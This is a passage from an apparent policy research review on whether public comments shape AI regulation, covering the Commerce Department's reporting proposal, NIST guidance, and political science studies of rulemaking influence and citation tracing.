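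Those questions would have covered training, security, ownership of the model's weights and the results of safety tests. The Bureau relied on President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI and the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the government collect information about industries important to national defense. Companies would have had to disclose test results, but the rule did not require a model to pass any test or give the Bureau power to stop a release.

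Comments closed on October 11, 2024. Three of them show the range of requests:

- The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) thought the Bureau had not justified quarterly reports and asked for annual ones.
- Omaar (2024), in *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security on Proposed Rule*, written for the Center for Data Innovation, objected to using computing power to decide whom the rule covered.
- IAPS's *Response to BIS RFC on Establishment of Reporting Requirements*, from a think tank that studies AI policy, asked for a voluntary channel through which company staff and outsiders could report to the government too.

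The Chamber's proposal would have saved companies work, but a developer can train and release a model in less than a year, so officials might have read about its tests only after the public was using it. Omaar had a better point, because a smaller model can acquire dangerous abilities as training methods improve. But with a computing threshold, a developer can tell before training starts whether the rule applies, which is hard with a threshold based on abilities. Without the think tank's proposal, the Bureau would have depended on what companies chose to tell it.

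The Bureau never published its answers. It had not issued a final rule by January 20, 2025, when President Trump revoked the executive order behind the proposal. The Republican Party had promised to repeal that order in its July 2024 platform, two months before the Bureau published the proposal. The election therefore explains the outcome much better than the comments do. The Defense Production Act remained in force, so a later administration could propose similar reports.

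### Explanations for the changes

The table compares the first version of each safety provision with the latest. It separates changes that officials credited to comments from changes with another likely cause.

| Safety provision | Change | Explanation |
|---|---|---|
| NIST: roles for companies other than the developer | Strengthened | NIST credits comments |
| NIST: advice on chemical, biological and cyber misuse | Strengthened | Listed apart from changes based on comments; a presidential memorandum had asked for guidance |
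| NIST: conditions for releasing weights | Weakened | NIST credits comments, though NTIA's report pointed the same way |
| NIST: unacceptable level of risk set in advance | Weakened | Partly matches GovAI researchers' advice; not on NIST's list of main updates |
| NIST: independence of red teams | Weakened | Not on NIST's list |
| NIST: disclosure to independent recipients | Dropped | Not on NIST's list |
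| EU: loss of control as a compulsory risk | Unchanged | Survived three rounds of feedback |
| EU: discrimination as a compulsory risk | Weakened, then partly restored | Drafters credit feedback in general; lawmakers objected to the weaker version |
| EU: outside evaluators | Kept, with exemptions | Companies and the US government pressed for a weaker Code; no public explanation of each exemption |
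| US: reports on training and safety tests | Dropped | Change of administration |

An agency's explanation of its revisions is useful evidence, but the agency has a reason to credit commenters generously, because doing so makes the consultation look worthwhile. NIST could also list broad themes without linking any of them to a particular letter. The match between the glossary and Mozilla's comment is more convincing than NIST's thanks to 70 experts, although it involves only a few words.

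The missing explanations are harder to interpret. Staff may have loosened the advice on red teams because a commenter said that qualified outsiders were scarce, or simply while shortening the text. A political reason is also possible, because NIST finished its second draft after the November 2024 election. Officials who expected a less sympathetic administration may have softened the guidance, hoping their successors would keep it. To decide between these possibilities, a researcher would need the remaining comments and NIST's internal drafts, particularly any written between September and the election.

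## Statistical studies of whether comments change rules

Political scientists have collected comments on dozens or even thousands of federal rules and checked who got what they asked for. They have found that comments often change rules, though usually in small ways. They disagree about whether businesses do better than other commenters, and why.

Almost all of this research covers binding rules, especially on finance, the environment, transport and working conditions. Most AI dockets are requests for information (RFIs), so applying the findings to them requires knowing why comments change rules, as well as how often.

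### Information, lawsuits and political support

Agency officials don't run for office, so they have no obvious reason to do what a commenter wants. Researchers have proposed three reasons, which lead to different predictions for the two procedures:

| What the comment offers | Prediction for a binding rule | Prediction for an RFI |
|---|---|---|
| Information, such as data or an overlooked side effect | Specific, technical comments do best | They do at least as well, because officials have not settled on a text |
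| A threat to sue | Agencies accept legal objections, or at least answer them at length | Almost no effect, because there is rarely anything to challenge in court |
| Evidence of political support | Large groups and powerful allies do best, but the agency must still justify the rule on the evidence | Possibly a large effect, because officials may weigh popularity as they like |

The law limits how much weight agencies can give to a position's popularity when they write rules. After several letter-writing campaigns, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau wrote that it had to base its rules "on the facts and the law". The White House faced no such limit when it wrote the AI Action Plan, but it still left out copyright, so the number of comments alone evidently wasn't enough to get the issue included.

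Libgober and Rashin (2023), in *What Public Comments During Rulemaking Do (and Why)*, read 300 comments on 30 rules from six financial agencies and sorted what organizations offered into information and threats. They counted a description of what a group wants as information, and a warning that Congress might step in as a threat.

About 80% of the comments contained only information. Threats were rare at every agency, and richer organizations made them no more often than poorer ones. Libgober and Rashin also checked whether organizations that sued had commented first. Nearly all had, and all of those comments had included a legal threat. But very few threats led to a lawsuit.

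This is good evidence of what commenters write, but weaker evidence of why officials respond, because an agency knows a large bank has lawyers even if the bank's comment doesn't mention them. *Beyond Notice-and-Comment* (Holm and Goodwin, 2025), an earlier study of five energy and environmental proposals, found organizations filing massive comments that seemed designed for "packing the record" before a lawsuit. Someone coding such a comment by its wording might well classify it as purely informational.

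Holm and Goodwin also argue that courts encourage this style, because judges generally fault agencies for ignoring technical arguments but not for ignoring personal stories. Legal threats may influence agencies more now than when banks commented on the rules that followed the 2008 financial crisis, because the Supreme Court told judges in *Loper Bright v. Raimondo* (2024) to stop deferring to agencies' readings of unclear laws.

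### How often agencies agree

Early research, including two studies described in *Deliberative Rulemaking* (Wagner, West and colleagues, 2021), suggested that comments achieved little. In 1998 Marissa Golden examined about ten rules and found that most had changed after comments, but only one in a major way. William West later interviewed officials who had worked on 42 randomly chosen rules, and argued that agencies avoid fundamental changes because they have already worked on the proposal for years.

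Agencies also have a legal reason to avoid big changes to a proposed rule. A judge can strike down a final rule that nobody could have anticipated from the proposal, so an agency that makes a big change may have to take comments again. This puts a commenter with a new idea at a disadvantage once the agency has published its draft.

In *A Bias Towards Business?*, Yackee and Yackee (2006) analyzed over 30 rules and almost 1,700 comments from 1994 to 2001. They found that business commenters influenced the final rules but other commenters did not, and that business had more influence when it sent a larger share of the comments.

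*The Politics of Rulemaking in the United States* (Yackee, 2019) describes the method Susan Yackee used in closely related work. Coders read each comment and the proposed and final versions of the rule, then recorded how the rule had changed overall and whether the agency had made the main changes each commenter wanted. Rules tended to move in the direction the comments favored.

The older and newer results can both be right, because Golden looked at the size of the changes and the Yackees looked at whose comments predicted them. A rule that moves slightly in the direction business wanted supports both findings.

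The result for other commenters is less certain. According to Wagner and colleagues, businesses sent 57% of the comments in the Yackees' sample, and public interest groups sent only 6%. That 6% is about 100 comments, or roughly three per rule, which is so few that the Yackees could easily have missed a modest influence.

Shapiro, in *When Will They Listen?*, studied rules that received much more attention. He chose 12 with an economic impact of at least $100 million, from seven agencies, and divided the comments on them into 708 separate issues. Agencies made a change on 42% of the issues, but the rate depended heavily on the type of comment:

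| Type of comment | How often the agency agreed |
|---|---|
| Request for clarification | 54% |
| Request for a substantive change | 38% |
| Economic argument | 29% |
| Legal argument | 14% |

It made no difference whether one commenter or several raised an issue. Agencies rejected 65% of requests for stricter rules and 59% of requests for looser ones, but Shapiro did not consider the difference meaningful.

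Agencies wrote their longest replies to legal arguments but rarely changed the policy in response, which seems to count against the idea that they give in to threats of lawsuits. This may be because agency lawyers have usually checked a proposal before anyone outside sees it. The legal objections that remain are mostly ones the agency expects to defeat, and accepting one could mean abandoning the whole rule. So a threat to sue may have its main effect before the comment period.

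Shapiro also warns that agreement may be strategic. An agency can "over-propose", asking for more than it wants so that it has something to give back. For example, an agency that wants companies to report annually might propose quarterly reports, then agree to annual ones when companies complain. A researcher would record a successful comment, even though the agency got the rule it had wanted from the start.

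### Bias and the type of request

Agencies accept requests for clarification much more readily than other requests, so a group that mostly asks for clarifications will look influential. The following example is invented.

Agencies grant 55% of requests for clarification and 15% of substantive requests, regardless of who asks. Businesses and advocacy groups make 100 requests each. Businesses have already studied how they would comply with the rule, so most of their requests are about unclear wording. Most of the advocacy groups' requests are substantive, because they want a different policy.

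| | Clarifications | Substantive requests | All requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business | 44 of 80 granted | 3 of 20 granted | 47 of 100 granted |
| Advocates | 11 of 20 granted | 12 of 80 granted | 23 of 100 granted |

Business succeeds twice as often, although officials treat both sides identically. The type of request confounds the comparison because it affects the outcome and differs between the groups. A researcher can remove this particular confounder by comparing clarifications only with clarifications, and substantive requests only with substantive requests. Both sides then have the same success rates.

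With Shapiro's real rates of 54% and 38%, the same mix of requests would give business about 51 successes and advocates about 41. Such confounding could therefore produce a noticeable gap, but probably a smaller one than in the example.

Overall success rates also don't show what each side won. In the example, advocates obtained 12 substantive changes and business obtained three, so someone who cared about the content of the rule might say the advocates did better.

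But equal treatment at this stage doesn't prove that the two sides had equal influence. Businesses may have so few substantive requests because they settled the important questions with officials before the agency published its draft. Sorting requests into types is also partly a matter of judgment. When NIST added open-source repositories to a definition, as Mozilla had asked, it clarified a term in voluntary guidance, but the same change in a binding rule could determine which companies have to comply.

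Lobbying during White House review is a harder confounder to remove. The White House reviews important rules before the proposal and again before the final version. Yackee reports that between 2005 and 2011, the text changed by 18% on average when interest groups lobbied during the second review. A study that compares only the published versions could wrongly attribute those changes to the written comments, especially if the same companies both commented and lobbied.

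The official in charge matters too. *Personnel is Policy* (Bellodi, Morelli and colleagues, 2026) found that agencies often assign important rules to career officials whose politics differ from the president's. Those rules take longer, draw more negative comments and are more likely to end up in court. If political leaders also rewrite such rules more heavily, negative comments and large changes would occur together even if nobody had read the comments.

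### Wealth and the Dodd-Frank rules

The most detailed study of money and comments concerns the Dodd-Frank Act, the 2010 law that tightened financial regulation after the 2008 financial crisis. In *Inequality in Agency Rulemaking*, Carpenter, Dagonel and colleagues (2024) collected 264,709 comments from 239 dockets at seven agencies. They excluded comments from individuals and matched 52,672 of the rest to 5,869 organizations whose wealth or political spending they could measure.

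Wealthier organizations were more likely to comment, even among organizations of the same type. Nonprofits that commented had average assets of about $98 million, compared with $9 million for those that did not. For credit unions, the averages were $675 million and $183 million. For-profit organizations also commented more often. About 12% of commercial banks commented on at least one rule, compared with 2% of credit unions and 0.2% of other nonprofits.

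Carpenter and colleagues then measured success by counting the words in phrases, each at least ten words long, that appeared in both a comment and the final rule but not in the proposal. Phrases that long rarely match by chance. By this measure, wealthier banks and other companies were more successful, while the pattern for nonprofits was less clear.

The advantage of wealth seemed to come mostly from expertise. Wealthy companies filed comments with more financial terms and legal citations, and those comments shared more text with the final rule. Each extra legal citation was associated with about 14 more shared words. Among publicly traded companies, technical and legal language accounted for much of the link between wealth and success, while campaign donations and spending on lobbyists explained very little of it. Nonprofits with more volunteers were no more successful than those with fewer.

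Occupy the SEC, an activist group, received one of the highest scores. It wanted limits on banks' investments to also cover the personal investments of their top employees, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) made exactly that change to the rule. This supports the idea that expertise can influence rules without great wealth.

The measure has serious weaknesses. The researchers acknowledge that an agency and a commenter may both have copied a phrase from somewhere else. Longer comments also contain more technical terms and have more chances to share a phrase with the rule. The main models of expertise and success do not adjust for length, so part of the apparent benefit of expertise may come from writing more.

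The most important problem is that Carpenter and colleagues searched the whole final rule, including the preamble, where the agency explains its decisions and discusses the comments. If an agency repeated a bank's argument to reject it, the bank's score would still rise. The researchers checked the highest-scoring comments and found that officials had taken each one seriously and often changed the policy. That is reassuring about those comments, but it is weaker evidence about the thousands with lower scores.

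*Who Gets Heeded?* (2026) describes a study in which Love tracked changes in the binding text of 854 federal rules from 2017 to 2023. About two thirds of the times an agency cited a comment, it did not change that text in response. As Tran and colleagues summarize it, Love argues that agencies acknowledge comments to build a record they can defend in court while keeping control of the policy.

The distinction may also explain why two earlier studies of SEC rules disagreed. Carpenter and colleagues report that Ban and You found that organizations with more lobbying resources were more likely to be named in the preamble. Rashin found no link between commenters' resources and whether they secured policy changes. Resources may therefore help commenters get an agency's attention more than they help them change its rules, though two studies of one agency are not enough to establish that.

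*Who Gets Heeded?* examines Environmental Protection Agency rules one obligation at a time, which is sensible because a long rule can tighten one duty and loosen another. The paper also notes that counting the binding words in a rule can miss waivers and exemptions, and can fail to separate duties on companies from duties on the agency. An exemption may be worth more to a company than any change to the main requirement.

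### Mass campaigns

Most comments from individuals are part of organized campaigns. Judge-Lord's *Public Pressure* uses software similar to plagiarism detectors to trace over 80% of public comments on draft rules to 100 organizations. Most of these organizations were public interest groups. Campaigns by narrow private interests posing as popular movements were rare.

Mass comment campaigns don't seem to change many rules. *Lost in the Flood?* (2019), by Balla and colleagues, covers more than 1,000 campaigns on Environmental Protection Agency rules between 2012 and 2016. The agency responded to them in limited procedural ways but not substantively.

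Judge-Lord objects that Balla and colleagues compared form letters with technical comments as if they were alternatives. The Sierra Club, for instance, may send a long legal analysis and also ask its members to write. The letters are meant to add pressure in support of the analysis, so a fair comparison would test whether the analysis has more influence when letters accompany it.

Judge-Lord's *Policy Influence* groups commenters who wanted the same thing into coalitions. Research assistants compared each coalition's requests with the final rule and scored the result from −2, when the rule moved the opposite way, to 2, when the coalition got most of what it wanted. The main analysis covers 228 coalitions, some of them single organizations that lobbied alone.

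Two coalitions that commented on environmental rules each got some of what they wanted and scored 1. The first, made up of 15 groups, gathered about 944,000 comments in support of a rule on which waters federal law protects. The second, three groups led by Earthjustice, backed a rule on fine particles in the air without a mass campaign.

Judge-Lord found little evidence across the whole sample that campaigns increased success. Coalitions that supported the proposed rule scored about 1.5 points higher than those that opposed it, a much bigger difference than any campaign made. Agencies often finalize a rule with few changes, which counts as success for its supporters regardless of what they wrote. A request for information (RFI) contains no proposal to support, but agreeing with what officials already want probably gives a similar advantage.

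Campaigns by public interest groups were associated with worse results. This doesn't mean the letters did harm, because such groups often campaign when they expect to lose. A campaign attracts members and donors and prepares the group for the next fight. Businesses have less reason to spend money on a hopeless cause. A campaign may therefore partly be a sign that a group was already losing, which is another case of confounding.

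Judge-Lord also states in the summary that coalitions did better when they had more members of Congress on their side, but the detailed model gives little support for this. After adjusting for other factors, each additional legislator was associated with a change of about 0.01 points, which is practically zero.

Unlike the Yackees, Judge-Lord found no advantage for coalitions dominated by business. This may be because his sample leans heavily towards rules that attracted many comments, while theirs consisted mostly of rules that few people noticed. In her review, Yackee suggests that business has more influence when nobody opposes it.

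Who signs a joint comment may also matter. Dwidar (2021), in *Diverse Lobbying Coalitions and Influence in Notice-and-Comment Rulemaking*, analyzed comments that organizations co-signed on nearly 350 rules. Agencies favored coalitions that combined different types of organization, but showed no preference for bipartisan or business-dominated ones. Larger and better-funded coalitions also had more influence, especially on rules that received little public attention.

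### Whether agencies adopt a new framing

Comments can also change how an agency describes a problem. The best evidence concerns environmental justice, the idea that pollution and its remedies should not fall unfairly on poor or minority communities. *Making Policy About Distributive Justice* (Judge-Lord 2022) compared 13,179 pairs of draft and final rules from 40 agencies, which had received 42 million comments. Agencies more often changed the final rule to address environmental justice when groups raised concerns about it.

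Comments can change an agency's discussion of a policy more easily than the policy itself. *The Environmental Justice Movement and Bureaucratic Policymaking*, which includes a close reading of 182 rulemakings, reports that agencies rarely addressed environmental justice in ways that activists found acceptable. Frontline community groups and tribal governments were among the least likely to get the substantive changes they wanted. Change was more likely when public interest lawyers raised the same concern, which again suggests that legal and technical skill matters.

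The effect of comments also depended on the agency's first draft. According to Judge-Lord's *Conclusion*, agencies were more likely to add a discussion of environmental justice if they received many comments. But if the draft already discussed the subject, rules with more comments were less likely to change. Judge-Lord thinks agencies had anticipated the scrutiny and settled their position in advance.

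An agency could similarly respond to comments about loss of control of AI by adding a paragraph on the danger without changing its requirements. Researchers who counted how often the phrase appears would classify this as a success for safety advocates. The pattern also suggests that it is harder to change how an agency treats a risk it has already discussed than to get it to mention one it has left out.

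### Changes before a proposal is published

Studies that start with the published proposal miss whatever happened earlier. Sant'Ambrogio and Staszewski, in *Democratizing Rule Development*, argue that agencies make many of their most important decisions well before that point. The earlier period is also when officials most need outside information and are most open to alternatives.

In one set of air-pollution rules that Wagner and colleagues discuss, industry contacted the Environmental Protection Agency an average of 84 times per rule before the agency published its proposal. Public interest groups had little contact with the agency at that stage. They later commented on fewer than half of the rules and sent an average of 2.4 comments per rule, compared with 35 from industry.

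Those 84 contacts could make business look weaker in a statistical study than it was. If a company has already persuaded the agency to drop a requirement, the requirement never appears in the proposal. The company has nothing left to ask for, and a comparison of the proposal with the final rule shows no change.

Wagner and colleagues followed 125 rules from the early 1980s to 2009 throughout their history, including later revisions. The rules covered chemical testing, worker protection and broadcasting, each under a different agency. All three agencies consulted outsiders extensively, and people influenced the rules both before and after the official comment period. But the process differed so much between agencies that the researchers warn against generalizing from any one of them.

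The closest thing to a study of RFIs concerns advance notices, in which an agency asks the public questions before it drafts a rule. Yackee describes work she and colleagues did on 36 Transportation Department rules that began this way, using a sample of almost 500 comments. Early commenters seemed to strongly influence what the agency proposed, and in some cases they helped stop a rule they didn't want. She calls the evidence suggestive because the researchers had no earlier draft to compare with the proposal.

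This is encouraging for people who answer RFIs on AI, but their situation is only partly similar. The Transportation Department was considering binding rules, so anyone who answered its questions could comment again later and then sue. The officials behind CAISI's request on AI agents could learn just as much from the answers, but they faced less risk if they ignored them.

### How far the findings apply to AI

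The finding most likely to carry over to AI is that detailed, technical comments do better than general ones. Officials who write AI policy need information they lack. Developers have a lot of it, and so do some small safety organizations. METR, for example, can describe from its own work how to test a frontier model. A safety group with expertise but little money might therefore do better than the averages from finance suggest.

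Threats to sue should matter much less for most AI documents. However, Yackee also found, in a study of 40 rules, that agencies responded less to interest groups when Congress had given them clear instructions. Congress has passed no general law on the safety of frontier models, so agencies have more freedom to follow a persuasive comment. But without such a law, they also have little power to impose duties on developers.

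The results on wealth are the hardest to apply to AI. Large banks often share an interest in lighter financial rules, but some of the richest commenters on AI policy, such as Anthropic, have asked for more oversight than others. If wealthy companies influence AI policy more than other commenters do, the policy could become either stricter or looser. Safety arguments would probably do better when a large developer also makes them, and proposals that every developer dislikes would probably be less likely to be adopted.

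The older studies' findings about who wins in a comment period also don't apply to rules that never had one. In *Access Denied*, a report for the Union of Concerned Scientists, Minovi (2025) counted about 600 final rules from six science agencies in the first six months of President Trump's second term. The agencies had skipped the public comment period for 182 of them, or about 30%. That figure alone doesn't prove that the agencies were evading comment unusually often, because Wagner and colleagues note that agencies had long made about two thirds of their revisions to existing rules without formally inviting comments.

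Nobody can yet repeat the Dodd-Frank study for frontier AI, because the Commerce Department never finalized its reporting proposal. Researchers could do a smaller study like Shapiro's by listing every request in the comments on NIST's misuse guidance, separating clarifications from substantive requests, and checking which ones NIST granted to companies, academics and advocates. That would show whether companies still did better than the others when making the same type of request. It couldn't show how much the 2024 election affected the outcome, because every request went to the same agency and was subject to the same change of government.

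## Studies that trace the evidence commenters cite

If comments persuade agencies through their expertise, some of the sources they cite should appear later in the government's own documents. Researchers can look for those sources by tracing citations. For AI policy, they know a fair amount about which sources commenters send to agencies, but very little about which ones the agencies use.

### How to trace a citation

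Suppose a university laboratory tells NIST that anyone can cheaply remove the safety training from an open-weight model, and cites a paper in a footnote. A researcher would trace the paper in four steps:

1. Extract the footnote, along with the sentence it supports.
2. Match the footnote to a known paper. Footnotes are often incomplete, so software looks them up in databases of academic work and records the title, the authors and whether a journal or conference has published the paper.
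3. Classify the commenter, in this case as a university.
4. Look for the same paper, or the same claim, in the document that NIST published after the comment period.

The fourth step is much more informative if NIST published a draft before it took comments, because a researcher can then check whether the draft already cited the paper. If an agency names commenters in its footnotes, a researcher can trace the letter itself instead of its sources.

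### Sources in 40 federal AI dockets

Tran and colleagues carried out the first three steps for AI. They searched the *Federal Register* for eight terms, including "frontier model" and "open weight model", and got 208 results. They kept 40 dockets from ten agencies. Each docket had to be strongly related to AI, and the agency had to have followed it with a document such as guidance or a report.

The paper doesn't list the 40 dockets. They probably include the Action Plan docket, since some of the comments came from NITRD. The Commerce Department's 2024 reporting proposal probably didn't meet the requirement for a government response, because it never led to a final rule. The model of evidence types covers all 2,664 comments that remained after filtering, but these come from only 26 dockets, so the filters apparently removed every comment from the other 14.

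The researchers used Gemini 2.5 Flash to extract the citations, with separate prompts for hyperlinks, footnotes and reference lists. To test it, they marked the citations in 101 comments by hand. About 80% of the links Gemini returned were correct, and it found about 82% of the links they had marked. For footnotes and references, both figures were 81%.

The researchers then sorted 26,540 citations into four types. Websites made up 54% of them, research articles 20%, government sources 19% and legal sources 6%. They did most of the sorting with fixed rules, such as treating any address ending in ".gov" as a government source. A Claude model searched the web for the sources the rules couldn't place. The researchers checked 623 of the answers they had kept from the model, and 620 were right.

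Classifying the commenters was less accurate. Another Claude tool gave each organization an industry code and got 84% right in a test of 100. The final groups were probably more accurate than that, since a company with the wrong code can still end up in the broad group for businesses.

### Who cites research

A comment twice as long as another had about 2.4 times as many citations, so the researchers compared commenters at the same comment length. The table shows the number of citations their model predicts for a comment of typical length, and how often each group cited research and law compared with businesses.

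| Commenter | Predicted citations | Research articles, relative to business | Legal sources, relative to business |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business | 4.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Individual | 2.5 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| Trade association or coalition | 6.7 | 1.1 | 3.3 |
| Government body | 8.6 | 5.6 | 2.8 |
| Civil society organization | 9.3 | 3.4 | 2.2 |
| University | 9.6 | 8.2 | 1.2 |

A few of these differences could be due to chance, including the legal figures for government bodies and universities, but the main result is clear enough. Businesses cited fewer sources than every other kind of organization and relied mostly on websites. Trade associations, which often speak for the same businesses, cited law more than three times as often. Tran and colleagues suggest that companies and their associations divide the work, with the associations making the legal case.

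The researchers asked whether comments help industry achieve "information capture", in which companies gain control over a regulator by swamping it with technical material. They found little support for this, because businesses did not supply more evidence than other commenters. But their comparison isn't well suited to detecting information capture. Their model adjusts for length, so a company that swamped an agency with a 90-page letter would not stand out.

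Counting citations also misses some evidence. The researchers instructed Gemini to ignore any document that a commenter mentioned without a link, footnote or other explicit marker. If a company discussed NIST's AI Risk Management Framework for three pages without such a marker, the framework would not count as evidence the company cited. Part of the gap between businesses and universities may therefore come from academics' habit of footnoting.

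### Commenters who cite themselves

Of the 779 commenters in the self-citation analysis, 56% cited their own organization's work at least once. But 38 commenters, about 5%, accounted for 55% of all self-citations. They were 13 civil society organizations, ten businesses, nine universities and six trade associations.

Tran and colleagues' figures contradict their statement that businesses "most often refer to their own research". Universities wrote 40% of the research they cited, while businesses wrote about 16% of theirs. When businesses did cite their own research, about 64% of it was still in preprint, meaning posted online before any journal or conference had reviewed it, compared with 39% for universities. The business figure is based on only 117 citations, and the researchers present it as a lead for later work.

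Self-citation is a poor sign of bias in a field with few researchers. An organization that tests frontier models, such as METR, may have nobody else's results to cite. Bias is a greater concern when a company cites its own tests to argue that its product needs no outside testing, because an official can't easily check those tests.

Preprints were common in every group and made up 42% of all citations to research. Tran and colleagues mention an earlier study which found that the preprint share in AI policy documents rose from 5% in 2015 to 40% in 2024. Governments therefore seem willing to use AI research that hasn't been peer reviewed, which helps anyone writing about a model released a few months ago.

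In their most far-reaching claim, the researchers assign commenters roles from a well-known account of scientific advice. An "issue advocate" narrows an official's choices to the policy it prefers, and an "honest broker" widens them. The researchers call civil society organizations honest brokers because those organizations cited every type of source, and they call businesses issue advocates because businesses cited few.

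This doesn't follow from the data, because an advocacy group can cite ten papers, three statutes and a newspaper article that all support the same policy. The researchers acknowledge that they did not record which options each comment endorsed, so nobody can tell whether a comment narrowed or widened the range of options.

### Research on catastrophic risk

Tran and colleagues did not classify the papers by topic, so their results can't show how much of the research that reached agencies was about catastrophic risk or about evaluating models. They did collect titles and publication details, so a follow-up study could sort the papers by subject with fairly little work.

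Such a study would have trouble classifying much of the evidence on dangerous capabilities, which AI companies and testing organizations publish in reports on their own sites. The current categories would usually count these reports as websites, together with blog posts and marketing pages. Tran and colleagues list the unknown content of websites among their main limitations, and it may be the most serious one for this subject.

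The two-page minimum is another problem, because it would have excluded Zack Davis's one-page letter to OSTP and the statement on extinction that he cited.

The data also don't show why a commenter cited a paper. One commenter might cite a study of biological misuse to argue for restrictions while another cites it to argue that the danger is unproven, and each would count as one research citation. The researchers have already extracted the sentence around each citation, but someone would have to read those sentences to tell the two uses apart.

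### Research in the EPA's impact analyses

None of this shows whether an official used the evidence. To find out, researchers need a government document that cites its sources, preferably in two versions. US agencies produce such documents for many of their biggest rules. Costa, Desmarais and Hird explain in *Science Use in Regulatory Impact Analysis* that executive orders require agencies to justify every economically significant regulation with an impact analysis that sets out the rule's scientific basis and likely consequences.

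In *Public Comments' Influence on Science Use in U.S. Rulemaking*, the same three researchers (Desmarais, Hird and Costa, 2019) used these analyses to study how the research cited by the Environmental Protection Agency for one major air pollution proposal changed after people commented. They measured how closely the wording of each comment resembled the wording of the research. If the agency adds studies that resemble one group's comments more than those of other groups, that group may have had some effect on the evidence.

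Members of Congress and industry groups had the strongest effect. The researchers connect this to an old political science theory that an agency, the legislators who specialize in its work and the industry it regulates mostly exchange information with one another.

This design comes much closer to measuring influence than a count of what commenters supplied, because it starts from a change. But it covers only one rule. Similar wording is also a looser test than a matching citation, since a letter about mercury from power plants will resemble most papers on the subject. The EPA's staff could also have found a new study themselves at the same time as industry lawyers.

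The result for Congress may not hold at other agencies. In *Why Comment?*, Kinnard (2026) looked at letters from members of Congress on rules that the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) proposed between 2010 and 2022. The SEC cited longer letters more, but it did not cite committee chairs or members of the majority party more than their less powerful colleagues. The two studies measure different things, and a legislator's letter could affect an agency's choice of research without the agency naming the legislator.

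Researchers cannot apply the EPA study's method to the AI Action Plan because the plan had no published draft. NIST's guidance on misuse would be a better subject. A researcher could list the sources that NIST added in its second draft and check which of them had appeared in comments on the first.

### Letters that the SEC cites

The SEC makes it unusually easy to trace letters. When it issues a final rule, it discusses each provision and lists in footnotes the commenters who supported or opposed that provision. Du, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Comments that Count*, used these footnotes to study 25 rules on corporate governance from 2007 to 2023. They set aside more than 400,000 form letters, which left 6,621 individual letters.

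| Commenter | Letters | Average words | Favoring management | Cited in the final rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law and compliance firms | 197 | 3,137 | 77% | 71% |
| Public companies | 327 | 2,186 | 96% | 61% |
| Trade associations | 311 | 3,526 | 74% | 58% |
| Institutional investors | 834 | 2,680 | 23% | 52% |
| Labor unions | 44 | 1,621 | 2% | 45% |
| Academics | 188 | 5,091 | 29% | 34% |
| Individuals | 4,122 | 368 | 8% | 7% |

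Academics wrote the longest letters, but the SEC cited them about half as often as letters from publicly traded companies. After adjusting for length and a GPT-4 quality score, Du and colleagues found that these companies' letters received 69% more citations than academics' letters. They infer that regulators may care more about who wrote a letter than how good it is, perhaps because companies can afford to sue. Alternatively, the SEC may cite companies more because they know what a rule would cost them, and a score for general sophistication may not capture how useful that knowledge is.

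The SEC can cite a letter without following its recommendations, so the researchers also checked how the rules changed. They found 49 substantial changes between proposed and final rules, and classified each as favoring management, shareholders or neither. Each letter gained a point when the SEC cited it in discussing a change that favored the letter's side, and lost a point when the change favored the other side.

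The SEC's rule on share trading by company insiders shows how the scoring works. The SEC had proposed that directors and officers wait 120 days before trading under a new plan. The rule's footnotes cite the AFL-CIO, a federation of labor unions, among those who supported a long wait, and Chevron and FedEx among those who thought 120 days was too long. The SEC shortened the wait, in many cases to about 90 days. The companies therefore gained a point and the unions lost one, although a simple count of citations would have treated them alike.

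Public companies scored about a third of a point higher per letter than academics on this measure of changes. The SEC cited institutional investors, unions and trade associations more often than academics, but those groups didn't score significantly higher.

The scoring has a flaw that probably exaggerates the companies' success. Of the 49 changes, 28 favored management and 13 favored shareholders. If the SEC had cited letters from both sides every time, the letters favoring management would have scored much higher even without persuading anyone. Corporate pressure may have caused the tilt, but the footnotes can't show that.

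Du and colleagues use share prices to argue against the possibility that the SEC proposes strict rules it already plans to soften. Around the release of the final rule, companies whose letters the SEC had cited in making changes that favored management lost about 0.7% relative to the market. Other companies that had commented gained about as much. If investors had known what was coming, prices shouldn't have moved. The price changes suggest that the final rules contained news, but that news could as easily have come from a private meeting as from a letter. The researchers accept this and don't claim that the letters caused the changes to the rules.

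### Citations without influence

An agency has reasons to cite a letter it doesn't intend to follow. The most obvious is the duty to respond that Levin describes, because a footnote naming the objectors helps the agency defend its rule in court. The footnote shows that someone read the letter, or at least categorized it.

A citation in a final rule may also just record agreement. When the SEC proposed that companies explain why they buy back their own shares, Senators Marco Rubio and Tammy Baldwin wrote in support. The final rule cites their letter, as Kinnard recounts, but the SEC kept that requirement largely as proposed. The senators' support may have helped the SEC resist companies that wanted weaker rules, or the SEC might have kept the requirement without it.

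A shared source is even harder to interpret. A researcher tracing citations would find a match between the Stanford letter and NTIA's report on open-weight models, because NTIA cites the paper behind the letter's test of marginal risk. But NTIA's staff may well have known the paper before they received the letter. To show that the letter mattered, the researcher would need evidence that they didn't, such as an earlier draft or an internal email.

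Agencies also change many things that no commenter mentioned. *Who Gets Heeded?* matched comments to 12,243 obligations in proposed EPA rules. The agency revised 69% of the obligations that five or more commenters had addressed and 51.5% of the rest. This difference may not reflect responsiveness to comments, because it was too uncertain to count as a finding in comparisons of obligations within the same rule. Most of the revised obligations had attracted no comments. If half of a rule changes anyway, some of the changes will coincidentally match what a commenter wanted.

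### Comments without citations

A missing citation also proves little, because an official may accept a paper's conclusion and write guidance based on it without citing it. *Evidence for studying interactions between science and policy* (2026) examined Overton, a large database of policy documents and the sources they cite, and found that government documents are less likely to cite academic research than those of other organizations.

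Policy documents also tend to cite earlier policy documents, which can hide where an idea came from. If NTIA took a point from a commenter's paper and NIST then took it from NTIA's report, NIST's footnote would cite only the report.

Some of the most useful comments have nothing to cite. A commenter needs no research to point out that a sentence is ambiguous, and Shapiro found that agencies often grant requests to clarify wording. Mozilla made such a request about a definition in NIST's misuse guidance. A developer that reports an unpublished test result also gives officials new information that would not show up in a count of its footnotes.

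Researchers can avoid part of this problem by tracing claims instead of sources, as *The Environmental Justice Movement and Bureaucratic Policymaking* did with concerns about unequal pollution. The same method could trace the claim that a developer can't recall an open model after release, whether or not a commenter cited a source for it. It would work less well for loss of control, which commenters describe in many ways.

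## Safety arguments that reached government by other routes

Dockets leave out meetings, dinners, congressional testimony and what officials read in the news. In 2026 the White House also made several important decisions about frontier models without opening a docket.

### Interviews about industry influence

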